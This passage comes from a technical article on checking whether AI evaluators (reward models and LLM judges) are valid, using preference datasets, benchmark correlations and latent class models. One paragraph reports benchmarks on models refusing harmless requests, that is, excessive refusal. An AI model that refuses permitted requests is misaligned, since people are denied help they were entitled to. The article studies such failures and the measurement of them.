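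Reweighting estimates accuracy on dataset B from dataset A by giving more weight to the pairs in A that are common in B:

estimated accuracy on B = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = P_B(xᵢ) / P_A(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt with its two responses, and cᵢ is 1 if the evaluator matches A's label and 0 if it doesn't. P_A and P_B are the probabilities of xᵢ in datasets A and B.

Suppose an evaluator is right on 80% of factual questions and 60% of requests for advice. Dataset A contains 80% factual questions and 20% requests for advice, so the evaluator scores 76%. If dataset B contains 30% factual questions and 70% requests for advice, each factual pair in A gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and each advice pair a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The estimated accuracy on B is 66%. This estimate is less certain because it depends heavily on the few advice pairs in A, which makes a thousand reweighted pairs about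 as informative as 390 ordinary ones.

The method works only if B's raters would label any given pair as A's raters would, and every kind of pair in B also occurs in A. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out both conditions for prediction problems in general.

| What differs | Can reweighting correct it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, if A contains enough of each kind of prompt in B |
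| Responses | Yes, if A's paired responses differ in the same ways as B's |
| Labels given to the same pair | No, unless the cause is a different mix of raters and A records who labelled each pair |

Weights change how much each pair counts, but not which response A's raters preferred. If A's raters like jokes and B's don't, no set of weights will recover B's preference from A's majority labels.

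Information about individual raters can help. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. A developer whose users resemble that minority could give those annotators' labels more weight. But if each annotator labelled the same number of pairs, an evaluator could score 80% on the whole dataset without ever agreeing with that 18%, so the developer can't tell from the overall score alone how often the evaluator agrees with those annotators.

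This works only if each kind of rater saw each kind of pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of a dataset in which people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics and tend to like the jargon-filled answers they get. Other users rarely ask such questions, so the dataset can't show what they would think of the answers, however much weight their labels get.

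Another option is to state the preference in the prompt, so that raters with different preferences are represented by different prompts. Evaluators may not follow the stated preference, however. *RMGAP* uses prompts that each make a different candidate response the only appropriate one, and the best of 24 reward models picked the right response only 49.27% of the time.

### Features that never vary, or only vary together

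Suppose the two responses in each dataset A pair are equally formal, but 40% of dataset B's pairs contain one formal and one informal response. P_A is zero for those mixed pairs, so calculating their weights would require dividing by zero. Reweighting can only estimate the evaluator's accuracy on the other 60% of B. If that estimate is 80%, accuracy on B as a whole could range from 48%, if the evaluator gets all the mixed pairs wrong, to 88%, if it gets them all right. More labels for A wouldn't narrow this range.

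The connectivity measure that Pukdee and colleagues use to study reward model training can help detect such gaps. A developer can calculate it from A's pairs and B's responses, without any labels from B, and so can check coverage before paying for new labels. In the researchers' simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

Problems also arise when two features vary but nearly always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the correct reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and labelled every pair by that rule. They then trained reward models on samples in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, and tested them on similar pairs and on pairs in which the correlation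 was negative:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by less than two points on similar pairs but by almost seven on reversed pairs. Ordinary validation would barely have detected the problem. Raters with different values can't explain the drop, because the labelling rule never changed. The concern also applies to real data, since the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset. Reweighting is possible in principle, because some truthful responses ignore instructions and some untruthful ones follow them, but the estimate would rest on a small number of unusual pairs.

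In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar asked what people focused on helpfulness would choose if they saw red-teaming prompts, and what people focused on harmlessness would choose in ordinary conversations. They couldn't answer this with the original HH-RLHF labels, because the dataset's instructions changed along with its prompts. They therefore used a version in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had given each pair two synthetic labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

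One study specified which objective its reward models should apply. When training paired each objective with only its own type of prompt, three designs did well on those pairings but all scored just below 55% when the pairings were swapped. Accuracy rose as the training data included more swapped pairings. Designs that separated the objective from the type of prompt also helped, especially when the training data contained few swapped pairings.

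### Relabelling a common sample

That experiment was possible only because the same pairs had labels for both objectives. A developer can create this overlap for any two datasets by drawing a random sample of pairs from each, hiding the original labels, and having both kinds of rater label every pair, each following their own instructions. The agreement between the two new sets of labels is d, so the bound applies again. With 400 pairs and 70% agreement, the margin of error on d is about 4.5 percentage points either way. Some of the disagreement will be random error, which repeat labels can help estimate.

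The sample should include pairs from both datasets, since relabelling only A's pairs can't show what raters prefer on features that never vary in A. Results for each dataset's pairs are also worth reporting separately, because the raters may agree on one set and not the other.

Once the sample exists, the developer can run the evaluator on it and measure its agreement with both groups. The bound is still useful for an evaluator that is no longer available, as long as its agreement with A is known for the same pairs or a random sample of similar pairs.

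Only the pairs on which A and B disagree can make an evaluator's agreement with A differ from its agreement with B, so those pairs are the ones to read closely. Suppose A and B disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, and the evaluator agrees with A on 18 of those and with B on 12. Its agreement with A will be six percentage points higher than its agreement with B, whatever it chooses on the other 70 pairs.

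Some labelling procedures are hard to repeat. Researchers can't order new Reddit votes on pairs they choose, and an Arena voter has usually written the prompt and knows what they wanted, which a new rater can only guess. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning pairs to a representative group of raters as the gold standard because it breaks the link between what people ask and what they prefer. But those raters would also have to guess what the asker wanted, so relabelling Arena pairs this way would measure something slightly different from the original votes.

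A language model or reward model can supply the second set of labels more cheaply, and Pukdee and colleagues relabelled UltraFeedback's test pairs this way. But d then measures agreement with the labelling model, and a developer would need separate evidence that this model makes the same choices as B's raters.

### When low agreement counts against an evaluator

The agreement bound also shows how much a poor score matters. Replace B with the correct labels for the quality that the evaluator is meant to measure, so that d becomes the share of A's labels that are right. If an evaluator agrees with A on only 30% of a group of pairs, its true accuracy depends heavily on A's:

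| A's labels are right on | The evaluator is right on |
|---|---|
| 95% of pairs | 25% to 35% |
| 50% of pairs | 20% to 80% |
| 20% of pairs | 50% to 90% |

Low agreement with A is strong evidence against the evaluator in the first row, almost uninformative in the second, and a good sign in the third. In the third row, an evaluator that agreed with A on 90% of pairs could be right on at most 30% of them.

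For an evaluator meant to measure safety, Arena's votes on refusals of toxic requests probably belong near the bottom of this table, because the voters usually chose the unsafe response. Arena's votes on ordinary questions may be a reasonable standard if the same evaluator is also meant to measure whether answers are direct and specific. A developer therefore has to judge a source separately for each kind of pair and each intended quality. It is best to do this before seeing the evaluator's scores, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss any dataset on which the evaluator does badly as measuring the wrong thing.

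## Can an evaluator agree with every dataset and still be wrong?

Suppose each of three datasets contains 100 preference pairs, and the better response is longer in 80 of them and shorter in the other 20. In every dataset, the raters choose the better response whenever it is longer, but when it is shorter, they pick the longer response 15 times out of 20. A rule that always picks the longer response then agrees with the raters on 95 pairs in each dataset, while an evaluator that always picks the better response agrees on only 85.

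A developer comparing the two would keep the word counter, and a fourth dataset with the same tendency would only make that choice look safer. The preference for length is a shared bias here, a preference common to several sources that isn't part of what the developer wants to measure. A developer can at least tell from conflicting datasets that some of the labels may be unsuitable, but has no such sign of a shared bias, because the evaluator agrees with every source.

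### Length-only and surface-only baselines

Raters in Arena, PRISM, MultiPref and Community Alignment tended to favour lists or other structured formatting, and those in the first three also favoured longer responses. These preferences can be reasonable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow and a long answer may contain something that a short one leaves out. They become biases when a developer wants to measure something else, such as factual accuracy.

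The length-only baseline is the pairwise accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. For Arena and MultiPref, we can approximate it from the trait strengths that Findeis and colleagues calculated. A rule that picks the more verbose response, and guesses when neither is more verbose, has an expected accuracy of 50% plus half that trait's strength. PRISM's figure comes from Findeis and colleagues' earlier test of principles.

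| Dataset | How the rule identifies the longer response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | A language model marks it as more verbose | 58% |
| PRISM | A language model marks it as overly lengthy | 57.7% of relevant pairs |
| MultiPref, experts | A language model marks it as more verbose | 65–66% |
| MultiPref, non-experts | A language model marks it as more verbose | About 68.5% |
| MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo | A language model marks it as more verbose | 69% |
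| RewardBench | Direct comparison of length | 40.3% |

PRISM's raters tended to prefer longer responses, even though responses were limited to 50 words. The table has no rows for HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer or Community Alignment. Anyone validating an evaluator on those datasets should compute the baseline from the released pairs, which takes a few lines of code.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time in the released RewardBench data. The benchmark's designers had tried to stop evaluators from scoring well by favouring longer responses. A baseline check should therefore test both picking the longer response and picking the shorter one.

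Length is only one surface feature. Chen and colleagues also trained simple predictors that could see length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short sequences of characters, but had no means of judging whether a response was any good. They tested these predictors on pairs held out of training:

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Built into the pair | 54.7% |
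| RewardBench | Built into the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | Built into the pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

An evaluator that scores 70% on MT-Bench is therefore 20 points above guessing but only 2.6 points above the 67.4% achieved with surface features. Part of that 67.4% may reflect content as well as form, because character sequences carry some information about content.

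These results don't show that all the benchmarks share one surface bias. In the two cases where the researchers could train a predictor on one label set and test it on another, kappa fell to 0.16 and 0.11, well below the predictors' agreement within a set. Most of what they learned was specific to one label set. The part that transfers is more dangerous for a developer who relies on several datasets, because testing on another dataset won't expose it.

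### What reward models memorise from PRISM and Community Alignment

A reward model can also pick up features of how a dataset was put together. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same one-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets: PRISM, and the English part of Community Alignment. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the subsets. The researchers could then compare how well the model handled a pair it had trained on with how well it handled the same pair when it hadn't:

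memorisation = Pr(correct | pair in training) − Pr(correct | pair left out)

If the reward model gives the preferred response a 90% chance when trained on the pair and 40% when trained without it, memorisation is 0.5. A value near zero means that training on the pair made little difference, usually because the model could rank it correctly after training on the other pairs.

The researchers described every response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added information about the users and the models. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from these features, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

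In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each response mattered most. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of models that people usually prefer, and they memorised the pairs in which a usually unpopular model won. Arena also compares responses from many models, so this shortcut could inflate an evaluator's agreement with both datasets. It would not help in best-of-N selection, where the evaluator compares several responses from a single model.

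All of Community Alignment's responses come from one model, so reward models can't use this shortcut there. They instead memorised pairs from people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain the memorisation.

On unseen pairs from both datasets, the reward models relied too heavily on length and complexity. They could also rank unseen pairs correctly when people preferred the complying response, but had to memorise the pairs in which people preferred a refusal. An evaluator with these biases can do reasonably well on both datasets and still fail when a short answer or a refusal is better.

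Many of the pairs the models memorised were easy ones, in which the user had rated one response far above the other. A large rating gap strongly predicted success on training pairs but hardly predicted success on new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorise the difficult ones.

These findings are correlational. Each pair was missing from only five subsets, so the estimates for single pairs are noisy. The features explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. A smaller experiment with a larger model from the same family gave similar results. The researchers suggest testing reward models on user groups or response models that were absent from training, which an ordinary random split doesn't do.

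### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed a more general check for psychological tests. A measure should correlate strongly with other measures of the same quality, even those that use a different method (convergent evidence), and less strongly with measures of different qualities (discriminant evidence). An arithmetic test that correlates as highly with vocabulary tests as with other arithmetic tests may be measuring general schooling.

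Their multitrait-multimethod matrix puts both kinds of evidence in one table by measuring every quality with every method. For preference data, the methods are the sources. In this invented example, crowdworkers and GPT-4 each score the same responses for helpfulness and for accuracy:

| | Helpfulness, crowd | Accuracy, crowd | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Accuracy, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, crowd | 1 | | | |
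| Accuracy, crowd | **0.60** | 1 | | |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | |
| Accuracy, GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 1 |

The crowd's accuracy scores correlate at 0.60 with its helpfulness scores but at only 0.30 with GPT-4's accuracy scores. The scores depend more on the rater than on which quality is being rated. People who like a response may rate it highly on everything, and so may GPT-4.

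If we assume that each score is a sum of independent parts, we can calculate how much of the variance each part accounts for. Scores that share neither a quality nor a source still correlate at 0.20, so something common to all four columns accounts for 20% of the variance. Sharing a quality raises the correlation by 0.10 and sharing a source raises it by 0.40, so quality accounts for 10% of the variance and source for 40%. The remaining 30% is error.

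Suppose a developer validates two evaluators against the crowd's accuracy scores. The first captures only the crowd's general impression of a response (the 40%) and does not measure accuracy at all. Its correlation with the scores is √0.40, or 0.63. The second perfectly measures everything in the accuracy scores that the two sources share (20% + 10%), and its correlation is √0.30, or 0.55. Validating against the crowd alone therefore favours the wrong evaluator, and the developer can see why from the matrix.

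UltraFeedback provides only half of such a matrix. The correlation of 0.63 between its scores for truthfulness and instruction-following may mean that truthful responses follow instructions better, or that GPT-4 gives high scores on both to any response it prefers. Nobody can tell which without a second source that scored the same responses.

The matrix also can't detect biases that the crowd and GPT-4 share. If both give higher scores to long responses, length raises every correlation in the table and becomes part of the common 20%, where it looks like general merit. If both trust answers with web links when scoring accuracy, but not when scoring helpfulness, the links raise the correlation between the two sets of accuracy scores, and the increase looks like convergent evidence.

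A developer can check for a suspected bias by adding it to the matrix as another column. If response length correlated at 0.45 with all four sets of scores, it could by itself account for a correlation of 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20, which is the entire correlation between scores for different qualities from different sources. For a bias nobody has thought of, the best protection is a source unlikely to share it, such as people who look up every claim or a program that runs the code.

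### The approach applied to 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to language model benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias. They grouped each benchmark by the concept its creators said it measured. After dropping four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, they calculated the rank correlation between the model rankings from every pair of the remaining 48.

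The safety benchmarks for the same concept often did not correlate with each other, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently near or below zero. The capability benchmarks for the same concept did correlate, but they mostly failed to distinguish one concept from another. A reasoning benchmark often correlated as highly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark.

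Desai and colleagues also tested whether one underlying ability could predict which items each model got right on two benchmarks, or whether each benchmark needed its own ability. Separate abilities improved prediction by only 0.011 AUC for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other. This is good discriminant evidence because researchers designed the tests of excessive refusal to catch a failure that ordinary refusal tests miss.

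The scoring method had a large effect on the correlations between benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses matched to a correct answer, and free responses scored by an AI judge. The coefficient for a shared format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers grouped the formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient was slightly negative.

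Benchmarks may therefore agree because AI judges score them all. But the judges may not be the only cause, because they usually score open-ended answers, and writing them is a different task from choosing an option. Formats also weren't spread evenly over the concepts, which makes the two coefficients hard to separate.

Some benchmarks appear to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might fail because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

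Desai and colleagues caution that a weak correlation between two safety benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, because "bias" may cover several separate problems. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make unrelated capability benchmarks correlate because some models are better at everything.

### High correlations among reward models, unstable rankings among judges

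Two comparisons of evaluators seem to conflict on how much the choice of benchmark matters. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on five evaluations and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between the evaluations. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks and found that some judges' ranks changed drastically from one benchmark to another.

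A wide spread in model quality can by itself produce high correlations between benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general quality and an independent deviation with a standard deviation of three points. If quality has a standard deviation of ten points across models, two benchmarks correlate at 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. If quality has a standard deviation of two points, they correlate at 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31, even though the benchmarks are just as precise.

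Malik and colleagues had included three deliberately poor reward models, trained on data with reversed preferences. These scored 6%, 22% and 41% on RewardBench 2, and the other 14 scored between 50% and 73%. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without the three poor models gives:

| Correlation of RewardBench 2 with | All 17 reward models | Without the three poor ones |
|---|---|---|
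| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 |

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has a correctness part, which uses questions with checkable answers, and a human-preference part, which uses votes from Arena. The original RewardBench's correlation with those votes falls even further, from 0.94 to 0.26.

The spread therefore explains a good deal of the agreement with human preference and much less of the agreement among the other benchmarks. The 0.46 correlation is very uncertain. With only 14 models left, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8, and their scores on the human-preference part differ by only four points, so random error can easily reorder them. The agreement among the other benchmarks isn't fully independent evidence, since RM-Bench's prompts come from the same pool as RewardBench's.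 Malik and colleagues also found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the older benchmark.

In the other comparison, Norman and colleagues tested judges from nine providers, including models from as late as March 2026. They used 2,391 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 JudgeBench items labelled for objective correctness, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs. The abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but the results table puts Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a change of 15. MiniMax M2.7 moved the other way, from seventeenth to fifth.

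This instability comes partly from how close the judges were on MT-Bench. Their kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so neighbouring ranks were less than one point apart on average. On JudgeBench, the range was 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B's lead over MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench, 0.465 to 0.430, is too small to give a developer much reason to prefer it, but its deficit on JudgeBench, 0.283 to 0.715, is large enough to matter.

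The two studies are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Norman and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.51 between MT-Bench and either of them. In Malik and colleagues' results without the poor models, the human votes again agree least with the other benchmarks. A developer who wants to know whether an evaluator recognises correct answers learns relatively little from how well it predicts votes, and adding a second set of votes may not help.

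Norman and colleagues also emphasise how much lower kappa is than raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched 84.9% of the human votes on MT-Bench with a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement doesn't explain the whole gap. If the three labels (first response, second response or tie) were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77. The researchers excluded pairs that people had called ties from raw agreement but probably included them in kappa, so much of the gap may reflect how judges handle ties.

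### Consistency is not validity

An evaluator can also be consistent and wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues had 16 of the judges rate the same pairs several times. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, even though each response appeared in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose the response in one position 62.5% of the time.

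Some reliability statistics don't even describe the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined three statistics from the theory that psychologists use to assess exams. One of them, KR-20, measures how far a set of yes/no items rise and fall together. For K items with an average correlation of ρ between them, it is approximately

KR-20 ≈ Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

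Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, and 180 received usable verdicts. The correct verdicts had an average correlation of 0.098 between items, which gives a KR-20 of about 0.52 (0.5231 exactly). The judge's verdicts had almost the same KR-20, 0.5223.

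A marker that never makes a mistake would also score 0.52, so the figure should not be read as the judge's reliability. KR-20 depends largely on how much the answers differ in quality, for the same reason that a wide range of reward models raises the correlation between benchmarks. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only the answers, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

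The correct verdicts showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those the answer contained. These error rates come from one judge on 180 answers and may not hold elsewhere. The objection to KR-20 doesn't depend on them, because with one judge and one prompt, the judge's contribution can't be separated from that of the answers. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on correct labels too, to see what a perfect judge would score.

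### Changing one property at a time

There is some evidence that a shared bias toward longer responses has weakened. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench responses and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In MultiPref, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo chose the more verbose response about 69% of the time. Developers using a recent judge may therefore need to worry less about length than the older datasets suggest.

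The result covers one benchmark and one set of instructions, and the researchers don't claim that the bias is gone. A plain correlation also mixes a judge's preference for length with the quality of the responses. A judge that favors length could still show a correlation near zero if the longer MT-Bench responses were slightly worse, and an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if they were better.

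Controlled tests avoid this problem by changing one property and holding the others as constant as possible. In RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, a correct and an incorrect answer are each written in three styles, from plain to elaborate, which gives nine possible comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the incorrect answer has it in three, and the styles match in the other three. An evaluator that always picks the more elaborate style, and guesses when the styles match, scores 50% on average.

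The overall average can still hide a serious bias. An evaluator that chooses the incorrect answer whenever it has the more elaborate style, and the correct answer otherwise, would be right in six of the nine comparisons, or 67%. It is therefore worth reporting accuracy separately for the three groups.

Chen and colleagues add a second requirement. An evaluator should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. Bias tests usually check only the first condition, which a judge that always gives the same verdict would meet.

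They tested this on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Given the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin, some edits widened its scope, for example to all basins, and others made it stronger, for example by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Other edits changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of the clauses. Three people labelled all 478 edited items without knowing what each edit was supposed to do. The researchers kept an item if the majority agreed with the edit's intended effect and agreement for that type of edit was high enough. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

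Seven AI judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of those edits but changed on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Verdicts changed on 38.3% of the edits to scope and 26.2% of the edits to strength. The rate was lowest, at 21.0%, for edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

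| Judge | Keeps its verdict when it should | Changes its verdict when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |

Llama 4 Scout looks like the best of these three judges on the usual bias test but is by far the worst at detecting when a claim has changed. The researchers kept only edits where most people who read the sentences noticed the change.

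The seven judges are mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The detailed results concern one narrow quality. The test also has no usable data on length, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether adding words left a claim unchanged and the researchers excluded those edits. The abstract says that asking for accuracy has opposite effects on scope and strength, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet measured.

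A developer can build a small test of this kind for whatever quality matters in use. To test for factual accuracy, the developer could take good answers and change one date or name in each, then separately change only the layout. Because the developer knows what each edit changed, the test needs no preference dataset, and its correct verdicts can't be influenced by a bias that every existing dataset shares. People still have to confirm that each edit had its intended effect, as the disagreement over added words shows.

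## Can accuracy be estimated when no dataset is treated as the truth?

If three labellers make their mistakes independently, a developer can calculate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing the correct answer to any item. A labeller can be a group of raters, an AI judge or a reward model, so the evaluator being tested can be one of the three. The calculation goes wrong when labellers make the same mistakes, as AI judges often do.

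### Latent class models

These methods come from medicine, where a definitive diagnosis may be expensive, risky or impossible. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows a patient's true condition. They studied five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

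A latent class model treats the correct label of each item as a hidden category and infers it from the raters' labels alone. According to the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, the Dawid-Skene model estimates the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how likely each rater is to give each label to items of a given category. With two categories, each rater's errors are described by a false positive rate and a false negative rate.

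The usual fitting procedure, the EM algorithm, works like this:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the truth.
2. Calculate each labeller's error rates against that guess.
3. Recalculate how likely each item is to belong to each category, giving more weight to labellers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The model assumes that errors are independent once we know an item's true category, so one labeller's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. It also assumes that a labeller's error rates are the same for every item in a category. The second assumption often fails in real data, because some items are harder and everyone gets them wrong more often.

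The number of labellers determines whether there is enough information to estimate everything. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count the unknowns for yes/no labels and compare them with the number of independent frequencies in the data:

| Labellers | Groups of items | Frequencies observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
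| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Estimating accuracy without treating any dataset as the truth requires at least three labellers when there is only one group of items. A fourth provides extra information that researchers can use to test whether the statistical model fits.

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) proposed the design in the row with two labellers and two groups. It applies two tests to the same people in two populations, one with a higher disease rate. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are four error rates and two disease rates to estimate from six frequencies.

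A developer with one AI judge and one group of raters could use this design to measure how well each detects factual errors. Both would check the same responses, some from a weak language model and some from a strong one. The two models should make errors at different rates, as the design requires. But the strong model's errors may also be harder to spot, which would break the assumption that the judge and the raters each have the same error rates on both models' responses. The design doesn't work for preference pairs in random order, because the first response is then the better one half the time in both sets of pairs.

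### Three labellers with independent errors

Suppose labellers A, B and C choose the better response with probabilities a, b and c, whichever position it is in. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p_AB = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This can be rewritten as

2p_AB − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs of labellers. Multiplying the expressions for AB and AC, then dividing by the one for BC, cancels b and c:

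(2a − 1)² = (2p_AB − 1)(2p_AC − 1) / (2p_BC − 1)

so that

a = ½ + ½√[(2p_AB − 1)(2p_AC − 1) / (2p_BC − 1)]

If A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three terms are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's accuracy is then ½ + ½√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.90. Swapping the roles of the labellers gives 0.80 for B and 0.70 for C. The noise ceiling formula is valid only if two raters are equally accurate, but adding a third labeller removes that requirement.

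The estimates are less precise than they look. With 400 pairs, A's estimated accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Comparing A with 400 correct labels would give a margin of about three points.

The square root could also be negative. Accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 produce the same agreement rates as 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, so the developer has to assume which set is right. The usual assumption is that labellers do better than chance, but it can be wrong. Suppose C picks the safe response to toxic requests 90% of the time, while A and B pick it only 20% and 30% of the time, much as Arena's voters might. The agreement rates would be the same if A and B were right 80% and 70% of the time and C only 10%. A developer who trusts the majority would wrongly choose this second set of accuracies.

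### When two labellers share a bias

Now suppose A and B both favour longer responses, so more of their mistakes fall on the same pairs. A is still right on 90% of pairs and B on 80%, but both are wrong on 7%, rather than the 2% expected if their errors were independent. This raises their agreement from 74% to 84%. C's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so its agreement with each of them doesn't change.

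The formula now gives these results:

| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when A and B share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A and B look more accurate than they are because they make mistakes together, and C looks less accurate because it doesn't share those mistakes. The model is also overconfident about individual pairs. When A and B choose one response and C chooses the other, the biased estimates imply that A and B are right 99% of the time, but they are right only 82.5% of the time.

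The developer can't detect this from the three agreement rates, since the formula can produce three accuracies that fit them perfectly. It would return an impossible accuracy, above 100%, only if A and B agreed on more than 87.5% of pairs. In a master's thesis, Torrance (1994) found that latent class models erred in the same direction, underestimating the error rates of dependent observers and overestimating those of independent ones.

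This mistake is especially likely to inflate a reward model's estimated accuracy if one of the other labellers supplied the model's training data. The model will have learned some of that labeller's errors, much as B shares A's bias, and the formula will count those shared errors as evidence that both are accurate.

Walter and Irwig describe a real case of the same ambiguity. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The model's estimates of the share of true cases each reader missed were about 24%, 25% and 36%. These results are consistent with the third reader being less accurate, the third reader applying different criteria, or the other two making the same mistakes. The difference is also uncertain, because only about 5% of the men had the condition and the 36% estimate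 has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

### How many independent votes does a panel of AI judges contain?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether using several AI judges provides enough labellers. The study used nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets, where the task is to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. The judges also chose between the responses in 1,000 RewardBench pairs.

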